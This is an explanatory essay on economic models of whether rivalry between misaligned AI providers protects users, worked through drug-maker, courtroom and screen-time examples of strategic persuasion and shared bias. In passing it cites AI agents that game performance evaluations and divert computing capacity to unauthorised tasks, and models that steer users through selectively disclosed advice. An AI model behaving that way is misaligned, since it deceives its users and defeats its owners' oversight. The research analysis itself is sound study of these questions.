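# When Competition Between AI Providers Fails to Protect Users: Shared Incentives and the Limits of Rivalry

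## How could competition make misaligned AI serve its users?

Aligning an AI model means getting it to pursue what the people who rely on it want. Researchers usually treat this as a task for one developer with one model, but a line of economic theory that began in 2025 considers a market in which several companies offer models. None of the models is perfectly aligned with the user, but she can try them all. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) proved that such a user can sometimes do about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, because the companies' interests conflict. Whether she can depends on how those interests differ.

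### Where misalignment comes from

Here, a provider is any company or other body that trains or deploys an AI model and has its own interest in what users do. A provider is misaligned with a user when it would rank her options differently than she does. For example, a shopper wants the best product for her money, while the company behind her shopping assistant earns a commission on one brand.

Some providers are misaligned because their goals differ from their users'. Collina and colleagues observe that companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI produce models that reflect the companies' own incentives, and they cite existing concerns that designers train chatbots to draw users towards the designers' politics. Better training methods do not solve this problem. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on markets with many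 users, gives the example of a drug manufacturer that sponsors a model for diagnosis. However good alignment techniques become, the manufacturer may have little reason to apply them on the doctor's behalf.

Other providers try to give their AI the user's goals but fail, because training is imprecise and can produce goals that only resemble the intended ones. This often happens when training rewards a measurable stand-in for the real aim. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives the example of a software agent that works to pass performance evaluations and never delivers the software its owner wanted. Collina and colleagues model such failures as random, so that the AIs' goals match the user's on average, but any one AI may be far off. A single AI will then probably serve the user badly, while the average of many AIs will be close to what she wants, much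 as the average of many rough measurements is more accurate than most of the individual measurements. This works only if the AIs' errors are independent.

The theory is based on what each party would like the user to do, so the same mathematics applies to a company with a commercial motive and to an AI model that picked up an unintended goal in training.

### The doctor and the drug makers

The hope is that when providers err in different directions, a user who can choose among them may do as well as with an aligned one. Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults medical AI models about her patients. Each model favours the better treatment, other things being equal, but also favours the drugs of the company that built or sponsors it, so the doctor cannot safely rely on any single model. However, every drug has only one manufacturer, and when one sponsor wins a prescription, another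 loses it. If all the relevant drug companies have a model on the market, the simple average of the models' preferences exactly matches the doctor's.

The *state of the world* is the fact the user needs but doesn't know, here the form of illness a patient has. A *utility function* is a table of numbers rating how good each action is for someone in each state. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the illness has two forms and that drug A works better on form 1 and drug B on form 2. Each drug's maker values a prescription as the doctor does, but adds 0.5 when it is for its own drug.

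| Prescription and illness | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B | Average of the makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, form 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Drug B, form 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Drug A, form 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Drug B, form 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The maker of A would like the doctor to prescribe A even to patients with form 2, because it gets 0.7 when they receive the wrong drug and 0.5 when they receive the right one. The maker of B has the opposite bias. The two biases cancel in the last column, which is 0.25 higher than the doctor's column in every row. Adding the same amount to every row changes no decision, so the last column leads to the same prescriptions as the doctor's, even though neither maker's own preferences have moved closer to the doctor's.

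The cancellation appears in the table, which the doctor can't consult. She gets only advice, which each maker designs to serve its own interests. Whether the cancellation helps her depends on how parties with a stake in the outcome advise people, and economists had a theory of that long before chatbots existed.

### Advice from an interested party

The theory is called Bayesian persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied a sender who controls what a receiver learns, and a receiver who then acts in her own interest. The receiver is "Bayesian" in that she knows how the sender produces the information and revises her beliefs by the rules of probability, so the sender cannot simply fool her.

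Their example is a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the just verdict, and the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides what investigation to run (which tests, which witnesses) and must report the full outcome honestly. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of every 100 defendants, it incriminates 60, of whom 30 are guilty and 30 are innocent. The judge is just willing to convict at even odds, so she convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent of them all are innocent.

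The judge receives real information, but all of its value goes to the sender. Her verdicts are right 70 percent of the time, as often as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at a single file.

A drug maker with no rival can do the same to the doctor. Suppose 60 percent of patients have form 1 and 40 percent have form 2. The maker of B can deploy a model that recommends B for every patient with form 2 and for an equal number of patients with form 1. A patient for whom the model recommends B is then equally likely to have either form, so the doctor is just willing to follow the recommendation, and 80 percent of her patients get drug B. Her average utility is 0.38, the same as if she had no advice and prescribed drug A to everyone. With honest advice, it would be 0.5. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) examines this situation, with one misaligned sender and no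 rival, as the complement to the work on competition.

### Why the provider has to commit

The prosecutor's scheme works because he chooses the investigation beforehand and cannot hide the result. Economists call this commitment. In Kamenica's (2019) *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, the sender first chooses how information will be generated, and the receiver sees that choice. Chance then determines the state of the world and the message, and the receiver acts. This setup is more realistic in some applications than in others. A school, for instance, commits in the relevant sense if employers know its grading policy, even if the school already knew its students' abilities when it set the policy.

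An AI provider commits to a *conversation rule*, a fixed policy that determines the model's reply from the information the model has and the conversation so far. In practice, this is the deployed model, including its trained weights and any safety layer and refusal policy. Training a new model takes a lot of time and money, while a user can change her habits in an afternoon, so it is reasonable to assume that the provider moves first and the user responds. She doesn't need to inspect the weights, because she knows which product she is using and how it has answered her and other people before.

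Collina and colleagues also loosen the original theory in ways that suit chatbots. The exchange can run over many rounds, and each side can know something the other does not. The doctor has examined the patient, and the model has learned from more data than she could read. The user also has her own strategy, which might be to put the same question to every model, then show the most promising answer to the others and ask for criticism.

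The commitment assumption is one of those most likely to become outdated. Collina and colleagues say that it fits models with static weights and little memory between sessions, but that a theory without commitment may become more relevant as AI agents retain more state and change over time.

### What a rival changes

Now suppose both drug makers deploy models, and the doctor tries each for a while and keeps whichever serves her patients better. If the maker of A starts with a useless model that leaves her prescribing A to everyone, the maker of B gets 0.38 on average by its own table. If the maker of B then deployed an honest model, the doctor would switch to it, the 40 percent of patients with form 2 would receive drug B, and the maker's average would rise to 0.70. So the maker of B has a reason to offer a better model than its rival's. It may well offer one that leans towards B but is still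 worth more to the doctor than the useless model. The maker of A would then get less than the 0.80 it would get if the doctor always prescribed correctly, and it could win her back by deploying an honest model.

The process can stop only when the doctor gets good advice. In this example, the two makers' payoffs always add up to twice the doctor's payoff plus 0.5. Any arrangement that gives her a lower payoff than honest advice therefore also gives the makers less in total, and at least one of them would gain by switching to an honest model. Once both models are honest, neither maker can change the outcome alone, because the doctor can always turn to the other's model. This is an *equilibrium*, a situation in which no provider gains by changing only its own choice.

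Neither maker cares any more about the doctor's patients than it did before. The maker of B would still like everyone to take drug B, but it settles for giving honest advice because otherwise the doctor would listen to its competitor.

The theory compares the user's result with an *aligned benchmark*, the result she would get from a single provider that wanted exactly what she wants. In the example, that is 0.5. If conversations are too short to convey all of the model's information, even a perfectly aligned provider will leave her short of the ideal decision, and competition shouldn't be expected to do better. The claim is that competition can bring her close to this benchmark in every equilibrium, provided that some weighted mix of the providers' interests, with no negative weights, comes close to her own.

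The doctor in this example works out how good each model is and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised in this respect. They add that it assumes the providers are in equilibrium, in a game whose equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler settings. The analysis shows where a market could settle, but not whether a real market would get there or how soon.

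### How the proposal developed

Collina and colleagues combined two earlier lines of work. In AI safety, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed "debate" in 2018. Two AI systems argue before a human judge and each aims only to win, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In economics, researchers had extended Bayesian persuasion to several competing senders. The providers in Collina and colleagues' model care about what the user does afterwards, rather than about winning as debaters do. They may also agree with each other on some things, and there can be any number of them.

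Five computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania and Cornell University posted the first version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* on 18 September 2025. They presented the work as *Alignment via Competition* at a workshop of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and revised the paper in February 2026. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, accepted it for 2026. The abstract in the ICML programme adds a qualification that the earlier abstracts lack: in simulated markets, competition reliably helped the user when the condition on providers' interests held, but did not always help when the condition failed.

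The first paper covers a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, by four of the same five authors and dated 17 February 2026, covers many users who want different things. In that case, it matters whether a provider can offer each user a different model.

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, cites this work as related but studies a different way that markets might restrain misaligned AI. In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents that may divert some of it to an unauthorised task. Diversion leaves less useful AI work for production, which lowers the demand for labour and therefore wages. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. The restraint comes from prices and acts on an agent that its owner cannot fully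 control. It does not depend on users comparing rival advisers or on differences between providers' interests.

Those differences protected the doctor, because her drug makers disagreed over which drug she should prescribe. But they could also have agreed on something she did not want, such as prescribing a drug to patients who needed none. Neither would then have had a reason to give her better advice on that point than the other. Users of AI may lose the same protection if the providers all err in the same direction.

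## What exactly must be true for rivalry to serve the user?

The doctor did well because the two drug makers' biases cancelled exactly. Real interests rarely do, so a useful theory must specify how closely they must cancel and how much the user loses when they don't. Collina and colleagues do this with a single condition on the market as a whole, which they call market alignment.

### The market alignment condition

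Suppose a market has k providers. Write u(a, y) for the user's utility when she takes action a and the state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for provider i's utility in the same case. All of these numbers lie between 0 and 1. The market alignment condition holds if there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative, and a constant c such that, for every action and every state,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

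The weight wᵢ is how heavily provider i's interests count in the mix. The constant c can be positive or negative, but it must be the same throughout the table, so it doesn't change any decision. The alignment error, ε, is the largest gap between the mix and the user's utility in any row. For the two drug makers, weights of ½ each and a c of −0.25 reproduce the doctor's table exactly, so ε is zero.

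The weights describe how the providers' interests relate to the user's. Only the proof uses them, so nobody in the market has to know them. The condition is also easier to meet than the example suggests, because unequal weights can offset unequal biases. If the maker of A valued a prescription of its own drug at an extra 0.5 and the maker of B valued one of its own at an extra 0.25, giving the maker of B twice as much weight would still cancel the two biases.

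Every market meets the condition for some ε. With all the weights at zero and c at 0.5, the "mix" is the number 0.5, which is never more than 0.5 away from the user's utility. The size of ε matters because the theorem below guarantees the user the aligned benchmark minus 2ε. An ε of 0.05 puts her within 0.1 of the benchmark, while an ε of 0.5 guarantees her nothing.

Collina and colleagues also calculate how many AIs it takes to reach a given ε when each developer aims at the user's goals and misses at random. With m possible actions and n possible states, equal weights achieve an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of AIs exceeds

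[ln(2mn) − ln δ] / (2ε²)

For three drugs and three forms of illness, reaching an ε of 0.1 with 95 percent probability takes 295 AIs with independent errors, and an ε of 0.05 takes 1,178. The formula allows for the worst case, and fewer AIs would be enough if the errors were small or the weights well chosen. But users in a market with half a dozen serious competitors can't count on random errors averaging out. If the providers have opposed interests, as the drug makers do, two or three can be enough.

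### The condition as a shape

With two drugs and two forms of the illness, a utility function is a list of four numbers, or a point in four-dimensional space. The doctor's point in the earlier example is (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5). The weighted averages of two providers' utilities form the line segment between their points. Three providers generally give a triangle, and more can give a solid with flat faces. This shape is the *convex hull* of the providers' utilities. Adding a constant shifts the hull by the same amount in every coordinate. The condition holds if some such shift brings the hull within ε of the user's point, where distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate.

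A new provider enlarges the hull only if the point representing its interests lies outside the existing hull. A company whose interests match a rival's, or are a mix of several rivals' interests, does not enlarge it, however popular its product is.

In the formal definition, the weights sum to one, as a convex hull requires. Collina and colleagues remark that this is only for convenience. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change anyone's ranking of the options, so the weights can have any sum. The hull then widens into a cone called the *non-negative span*, which they use to describe the original condition in their later paper on many users.

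The condition can also be stated without weights, using a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. A group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with no negative weights, plus a constant, exactly when the group never ranks one option below another if every member likes the first at least as much. The options include gambles as well as certain outcomes. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) extends the theorem to imperfect fits. The group's utility is within ε of such a sum exactly when a change that lowers no member's utility never lowers the group's by more than 2ε.

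Here the user takes the place of the group, and the providers take the place of its members. The market alignment condition then means that any change no provider objects to leaves the user worse off by at most 2ε. So whenever some change would benefit her by more than 2ε, at least one provider would also gain from making it. That provider need not be aligned with her in general, and it may be a different one each time.

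### Why no weight may be negative

Suppose a provider wants exactly the opposite of what the user wants, so that its utility is 1 − u, where u is the user's utility. Giving the provider's utility a weight of −1 and adding a constant of 1 yields exactly u. If negative weights were allowed, this market would therefore count as perfectly aligned.

The user cannot exploit such a provider by doing the reverse of whatever its model recommends. The provider chooses its conversation rule knowing that she will make the best possible use of the answers. If reversing the advice helped her, the provider would instead deploy a model whose answers are unrelated to the truth. Any change that helps her hurts this provider, so neither it nor a second provider with the same interests would offer her something better.

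The same problem appears in the proof, which adds up one inequality per provider, each multiplied by that provider's weight. A negative weight would reverse its inequality.

### The game, step by step

The simplest of the three theorems concerns a user who tries the models and then relies on the best one. A hospital might do this when it runs a trial and signs a contract with a single supplier. The game has five steps.

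1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule without seeing what its rivals have chosen.
2. The user observes the rules, works out how well she would do on average with each one, and picks the best. A fixed rule breaks ties.
3. Chance determines the state of the world and what the user and the models can observe about it.
4. The user and the chosen model exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds.
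5. The user revises her beliefs and takes the action with the highest expected utility for her.

Every provider, including those she did not choose, then receives the utility its table gives for that action in that state. The maker of B cares whether the doctor prescribes B even when she is using its competitor's model.

The user always responds in the way that is best for her, so the providers can predict what she will do under any set of rules. The problem therefore reduces to a game among the providers.

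### The guarantee and its proof

Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of this game, the user's average utility is at least the aligned benchmark minus 2ε.

Let the benchmark B be what the user gets on average from the *user-optimal rule*, the conversation rule a perfectly aligned provider would deploy. Let V be what she gets in some equilibrium. If V is at least B, there is nothing to prove, so suppose V is lower.

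Any provider could replace its own rule with the user-optimal one. The user would then choose that provider, because she would get B from it and no more than V from anyone else. Let Pᵢ be provider i's average utility in the equilibrium, and let Qᵢ be its average utility when the user relies on the user-optimal rule. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so for every provider

Qᵢ ≤ Pᵢ

Multiply each of these inequalities by the provider's weight, which is not negative, and add them up:

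w₁Q₁ + … + wₖQₖ ≤ w₁P₁ + … + wₖPₖ

By the market alignment condition, the mix of the providers' utilities is always within ε of u − c. The left side is therefore at least B − c − ε, and the right side is at most V − c + ε. So

B − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε

The constant drops out, which leaves V ≥ B − 2ε.

The result does not require a particular number of providers. Two are enough if the user's utility lies in the non-negative span of the providers' utilities, but even a hundred may not be enough otherwise. Providers that don't help to form the user's utility do no harm, because they can have a weight of zero. In their later paper, Collina and colleagues state explicitly that a subset of the providers can satisfy the condition, and that the guarantee still holds when others enter the market, whatever their interests.

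The proof also requires less than a full equilibrium. The user is protected as long as no provider could profit by switching to the user-optimal rule. Providers don't have to find their best replies to their rivals, which is computationally hard in general.

Collina and colleagues point out that the proof needs the condition to hold only in the rows of the table whose outcomes can occur in equilibrium or under the user-optimal rule. If no sensible doctor would prescribe a treatment, the drug makers' preferences about it don't matter. The constant could also vary from state to state, since nothing the providers or the user do affects how common each state is. The result therefore still holds if a drug maker wishes more people were ill.

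*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* shows how much worse the user can do with a single misaligned provider. In its setting, she guesses the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, and the provider, which knows the answers, wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are statistically independent, the advice that best serves the provider gets her no more correct guesses than she would make alone. If they are related, the advice can help her, but it closes at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. Rivals that exactly satisfy the market alignment condition would close the whole gap, provided a model can give her all the information it has.

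### Three drug makers

Suppose three makers each sell a different drug. The illness has three equally common forms, each with one right drug. The doctor's utility is 1 if she prescribes the right drug and 0.4 if she prescribes a wrong one. Each maker's utility is half the doctor's, plus 0.5 if she prescribes its own drug.

| Prescription | Doctor | Maker of the prescribed drug | Each of the other makers | Average of the three makers |
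|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Wrong drug | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.37 |

All three makers are badly misaligned. Each gets a utility of 0.7 when its own drug goes to the wrong patient, but only 0.5 when a rival's drug goes to the right one. But whichever drug the doctor prescribes, exactly one maker gets the extra half point for having its drug chosen, so the average of the makers' utilities is half the doctor's utility plus one sixth. Doubling that average and subtracting one third gives the doctor's utility, so the condition holds with a weight of ⅔ on each maker, a constant of −⅓ and an ε of zero.

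Suppose that all three makers deploy useless models and the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone. She is right a third of the time and gets 0.6 on average. The maker of A gets 0.8, and the other two get 0.3 each. If any of them deployed an honest model, the doctor would use it, and each maker would get 0.67. The maker of A would lose from this change, but either of its rivals would gain by deploying an honest model.

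A partial improvement would not last with three makers either. Their payoffs always total 1.5 times the doctor's payoff plus 0.5, so whenever the doctor gets less than 1, at least one maker gets less than the 0.67 it would get by being honest.

The half points add up to a constant only because the doctor always prescribes one of the three drugs.

### A user who consults every model

A step in the proof fails if the doctor questions all three models and combines their answers instead of choosing one model. The proof compares each provider's equilibrium payoff with its payoff in one alternative outcome, which is the same whichever provider switches. When the doctor combines advice, what she does after A's provider switches also depends on what models B and C tell her, and what she does after B's provider switches also depends on A and C. The alternative outcome would then differ between providers,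 so their inequalities could not be added together.

Collina and colleagues therefore also assume that this user takes each action in each state with the same probability, no matter which provider switches to the user-optimal rule. With that assumption, the proof holds and the guarantee is again the benchmark minus 2ε.

The assumption holds whenever a perfectly aligned model could teach the user the best action given all the information she and the models have. Once she has learned that action, it doesn't matter which model taught her, and nothing the other models add will change her mind. A model meets this requirement if it can share all its relevant data, but may not if it is limited to a few short messages. For example, if it can report only one of two test results, the doctor's decision can depend on whether another model reports the other.

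### A user who makes mistakes

A third theorem relaxes the requirement that an aligned model could teach the user exactly what to do. The model now only has to teach her roughly how good each action is. This would not be enough for a user who always takes the action that looks best. When two drugs look almost equally good to her, a tiny difference in her estimates reverses the prescription, so it could again matter a great deal which provider switched.

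Collina and colleagues avoid this by assuming a less decisive user. She follows *quantal response*, a standard model of imperfect choice in behavioural economics. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to e raised to the power λ times its estimated utility. She usually takes one of the better actions, and a small change in her estimates changes her behaviour only slightly. The larger λ is, the more reliably she takes the best one. With m actions, she loses at most (ln m)/λ in expected utility through this imprecision, which for three drugs and a λ of 50 is about 0.02. She also tells each model, in every round, how good she currently thinks each action is, instead of choosing her questions strategically. A person might behave this way because of limited patience, or on purpose to get better answers.

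She is guaranteed at least what she would get from one model following a given reference rule, minus 2ε, minus a term for how much the outcome can depend on which provider adopts that rule. If the rule makes her estimates accurate to within η, that last term is at most e^(4λη) − 1. A larger λ therefore makes her behaviour more sensitive to errors in her estimates, although she also makes fewer careless choices.

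To show that the doctor's estimates will be accurate, Collina and colleagues assume that her information and the models' are *substitutes*, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. This assumption is plausible when the doctor and the model each have a noisy reading of the same underlying fact. It fails when two pieces of information are useful only together, as when the model knows the result of a blood test and only the doctor knows which patient the blood came from. If the assumption holds, a user and a model that keep exchanging estimates will come to agree on one that is close to the truth.

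The theorem guarantees estimates for three drugs within 0.1 of their true values, with 95 percent probability, only after about 180 trillion exchanges. This is a worst-case figure, and actual conversations may converge far sooner, but it means the theorem establishes a possibility in principle rather than a practical assurance. The theorem for a user who picks the single best model has no such requirement, which makes it the most useful of the three for thinking about real markets.

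### Why the providers must respond to each other

Without rivalry, pooling the advice of several misaligned models does not always remove their errors, even if their biases cancel. Collina and colleagues show this with a courtroom example. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and a judge hears from a prosecutor, who gains only from convictions, and a defence lawyer, who gains only from acquittals.

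| Verdict | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict a guilty defendant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convict an innocent defendant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit a guilty defendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquit an innocent defendant | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge's utility is the sum of the two lawyers' utilities in every row, so the market alignment condition holds exactly. The payoffs go up to 2 here, which only changes the scale. With full information, the judge would always give the right verdict and get a utility of 2.

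Suppose each lawyer prepares his evidence as if he had no opponent. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows only that two thirds of defendants are guilty will convict them all. The defence lawyer uses the same strategy as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. His evidence points to innocence for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. A defendant whose evidence points to innocence is therefore as likely to be guilty as innocent, and this judge acquits at even odds.

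The judge sees both lawyers' evidence, but the prosecutor's contains no information, so she can rely only on the defence's. She convicts half of the guilty and acquits everyone else, which gives her 5/3 on average. She would also have got 5/3 by convicting everyone without hearing any evidence.

The result changes once the prosecutor takes the defence into account. As things stand, he gets 2/3 on average, because half of the guilty go free. If he revealed the truth about every defendant, the judge would convict all of the guilty, so he would get 4/3 and the judge would get 2. He would have to give up convicting the innocent, but the defence lawyer's evidence already prevents those convictions.

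Two opposing lawyers protect the person judging between them only if each lawyer adjusts to the other. A company that builds its model as though its customers used no other model does not protect them this way, even if another company has the opposite bias.

### What the model takes for granted

The proof shows where each assumption matters and, in some cases, how much it costs the user when the assumption fails.

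Switching to the user-optimal rule wins the user over only if she can rely on the provider to stick to it. Without commitment, a drug maker could offer honest advice during the hospital's trial, then let the model drift towards recommending its own drug after the contract was signed. The guarantee does not automatically extend to communication without commitment, which economists study as "cheap talk".

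The user must also recognise a better model and move to it. If habit or the nuisance of changing means she moves only for an improvement greater than some amount s, the same proof guarantees her the benchmark minus the larger of 2ε and s. A user who can't tell good advice from bad has no guarantee, because a provider wouldn't win her by improving its model. The assumption that users can recognise a better model may be the most demanding one in practice, since people often ask a model for advice because they can't judge the answer, and many never find out whether it was right.

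Every provider in the mix must be able to deploy the user-optimal rule without a utility penalty for switching to it. If a provider's penalty is d, the user can lose a further d times the sum of the weights. In the example with three drug makers, the weights sum to 2, so a penalty of 0.05 could leave the doctor 0.1 worse off.

The original model assumes that all providers have the same information. The later paper by Collina and colleagues drops this assumption but lowers the benchmark to what an aligned provider could do with the information that all the relevant providers share. If only one drug maker has a trial's results, the theorem does not guarantee that competition will reveal them. Adding a provider can reduce ε, but it can also reduce the information that all the providers share.

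Finally, providers in the formal model gain nothing from being chosen, whereas real AI companies want customers. Adding a simple reward for winning the user would strengthen the proof, because it would give every rival one more reason to offer her the best AI, as long as she can recognise it. Income that depends on how she behaves afterwards, such as how many hours she spends talking to the AI, has a different effect. It gives the company an interest in her actions, which belongs in the provider's utility function, and every other provider may share that interest.

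## What happens when every provider leans the same way?

The three drug makers' biases cancelled only because every patient received one of their drugs. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. Each form of the illness is now severe in half of patients and mild in the rest, and mild cases do best without treatment. Suppose also that the makers share an interest in her prescribing drugs, because doctors who are used to treating the illness with medicine are customers for the whole industry. Each maker still gets half of the doctor's utility, but its extra half point is now split into 0.25 when she prescribes its own drug and 0.25 when she prescribes any drug.

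| Patient and prescription | Doctor | Maker of the prescribed drug | Each of the other makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, right drug for the form | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Severe, no drug | 0.4 | – | 0.2 |
| Mild, right drug for the form | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Mild, no drug | 1.0 | – | 0.5 |
| Severe or mild, wrong drug | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

Rivalry still corrects mistakes in which drug the models recommend. If the models recommended drug A for patients with form 2, the maker of drug B could point out the mistake, persuade the doctor, and sell more of its own drug.

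Nothing similar corrects the needless prescriptions. When a patient with a mild case gets a drug, even a maker that didn't sell it gets 0.65, compared with 0.5 if the patient gets nothing. The needless drug is therefore better than no drug for every maker, and under any combination of their interests that has no negative weights.

All three makers can settle on a model that recommends the right drug for the form of the disease but never reveals that a case is mild. The doctor follows it and gets 0.9 on average instead of 1. Each maker gets 0.78, compared with 0.67 if all the models were honest. If one maker's model told her which patients to leave untreated, she would choose its model, but the maker would lose at least 0.15 on every prescription it prevented. It couldn't make up the loss by steering a few patients to its own drug, because she would accept that only if the model prevented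 even more needless prescriptions.

### The part that cancels and the part that doesn't

Rescale each provider's utility so that the user's own utility counts exactly once. What remains is the provider's bias, which has two parts:

Uᵢ = u + s + dᵢ

Here s is the *shared bias*, which is the same for every provider, and dᵢ is the *provider-specific bias* of provider i. With weights that sum to one, the mix of all the providers' utilities is

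u + s + (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ)

A good choice of weights can make the terms in brackets cancel, but the shared bias stays in the sum however many providers there are. Smaller weights would reduce the bias and the user's utility in the same proportion.

For the drug makers, s is half a point for any drug, and dᵢ is half a point for the maker's own drug. Rivals don't share a maker's bias towards its own drug, but they don't oppose it either, so it doesn't cancel completely. It has no effect on the average of the makers' interests in a choice between two drugs, but it tilts the average towards prescribing by 0.5 divided by the number of makers when the alternative is no drug. That tilt is 0.17 for three makers and 0.005 for a hundred, while the shared bias is 0.5 in both cases.

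### Another hour

A smaller example can be solved completely. A user is deciding whether to spend another hour online. The hour would be good for her with probability 0.3. Her utility is 1 if she makes the right choice and 0 if she doesn't. The providers' models know whether the hour would be good. Each provider gets 0.4 times her utility, plus 0.6 whenever she continues, no matter whose model advised her. The last two columns of the table describe other kinds of provider, which enter the market later.

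| Choice | User | Usual provider | Opposed provider | Mildly biased provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, good hour | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Stop, good hour | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Continue, bad hour | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Stop, bad hour | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Without advice she always stops, and is right 70 percent of the time. With honest advice she would always be right, and each provider would get 0.58.

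A provider can do better for itself by using the scheme of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. Its model recommends continuing in every good hour and in three sevenths of the bad ones, which leaves the user only just willing to follow the advice. She is right 70 percent of the time, the same as with no advice, and the provider gets 0.64.

No provider can get more than that from a user who looks after her own interests, because she won't continue when the hour is more likely to be bad than good. If every provider deploys this model, each already gets the highest payoff it can. None can gain by changing its model, so this is an equilibrium for any number of providers.

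The market also has good equilibria. As with the two drug makers, honest advice from at least two providers is stable, and Collina and colleagues show that this holds whenever two or more providers can disclose everything. There are also equilibria in between. Any two providers can settle on the same model, which can recommend continuing in anywhere from zero to three sevenths of bad hours, and the user then gets between 1 and 0.7.

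With a shared bias, the user may therefore still get honest advice, but she isn't guaranteed it in every equilibrium. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows that when senders have directly opposed interests, full disclosure is always an equilibrium and typically the only one. In the market for another hour, every provider prefers the equilibrium that is worst for the user. If each provider started with the model it would deploy as a monopolist, the market would already be in that equilibrium and would stay there.

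### What a user keeps against one biased provider

A hundred providers with the same bias can thus leave the user exactly as well off as a single one would. It is therefore useful to know how well off a single biased provider leaves her. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, by Eric Yachbes and Eva Tardos, examines this question.

In their setting, where the provider wants the user to answer "yes" to as many questions as possible, its advice closes at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. She can always get at least half of the questions right by guessing the more likely answer to each, so the advice can multiply her score by at most 3/2.

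The proof relies on a conflict between the two scores. Suppose she gets a point for each correct guess and the provider gets a point each time she guesses "yes". If the true answer is "no", exactly one of them scores, whatever she guesses, but if it is "yes", both can score. Their combined total therefore has a fixed upper limit, so the more points the provider gets, the fewer are left for her.

The provider can always secure a fairly high score by drawing a second set of answers at random from the same distribution as the true ones and showing the user both sets without revealing which is true. Wherever at least one set has a "yes", "yes" is at least 50% likely to be correct, so she is willing to guess it. This gets the provider at least halfway from the number of "yes" guesses a fully informed user would make to the highest number it could hope for. Its best strategy must do at least as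 well, so the user is left with at most half of the possible improvement.

Suppose a user faces ten questions, each with a 30 percent chance that the answer is "yes". Alone, she gets seven right on average. The provider's advice raises that to at most 8.5, or leaves it at seven if the answers are independent. When they are independent, the provider can treat each question separately and recommend "yes" as often as it can while she is still willing to follow its advice. When the answers are related, she can also use its advice on one question to learn about the others, so the provider may have to give away some information to persuade her.

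Weak relationships between the answers help her only a little. If every pattern of ten answers is at least 95 percent as likely as it would be if the answers were independent, she gains at most half a correct answer. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six related questions in which the advice raises her score by a factor of 39/31, or about 26 percent. The largest possible factor is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5.

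These are upper limits on what the provider's advice is worth to her. The lower limit is zero, which is what she gains in the example with another hour, where there is only one question.

### One provider with the opposite bias

Now suppose an opposed provider joins the hundred. It gets 0.4 times the user's utility, plus 0.6 whenever she stops. It would get 0.52 in the bad equilibrium, but if it deployed an honest model, she would switch to that model and the provider would get 0.82.

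At first the newcomer could do even better with a model that identifies just a few good hours and recommends stopping in all the others. The user would be only slightly better off than before, but that would be enough for her to switch, and the newcomer would get nearly 0.88. The usual providers would then fall to about 0.28 each, and any of them could raise its payoff to 0.58 by being honest.

Only honest advice is stable, for the same reason as with the two drug makers. The payoffs of the opposed provider and any one of the usual providers add up to 0.8 times the user's utility plus 0.6. A weight of 1.25 on each of these two providers, zero weight on the other 99, and a constant of −0.75 therefore reproduce the user's utility exactly, which satisfies the market alignment condition.

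### When she does well anyway

The theorem guarantees the user a good outcome if the condition holds. It doesn't follow that she does badly if the condition fails.

If the opposed provider is replaced by one with a weaker version of the others' bias, the condition fails, because every provider now leans towards continuing. The new provider gets 0.6 times the user's utility, plus 0.4 whenever she continues. The smallest possible alignment error is ⅓, so the theorem guarantees her only 1 − ⅔ = ⅓, which is less than she gets without any advice.

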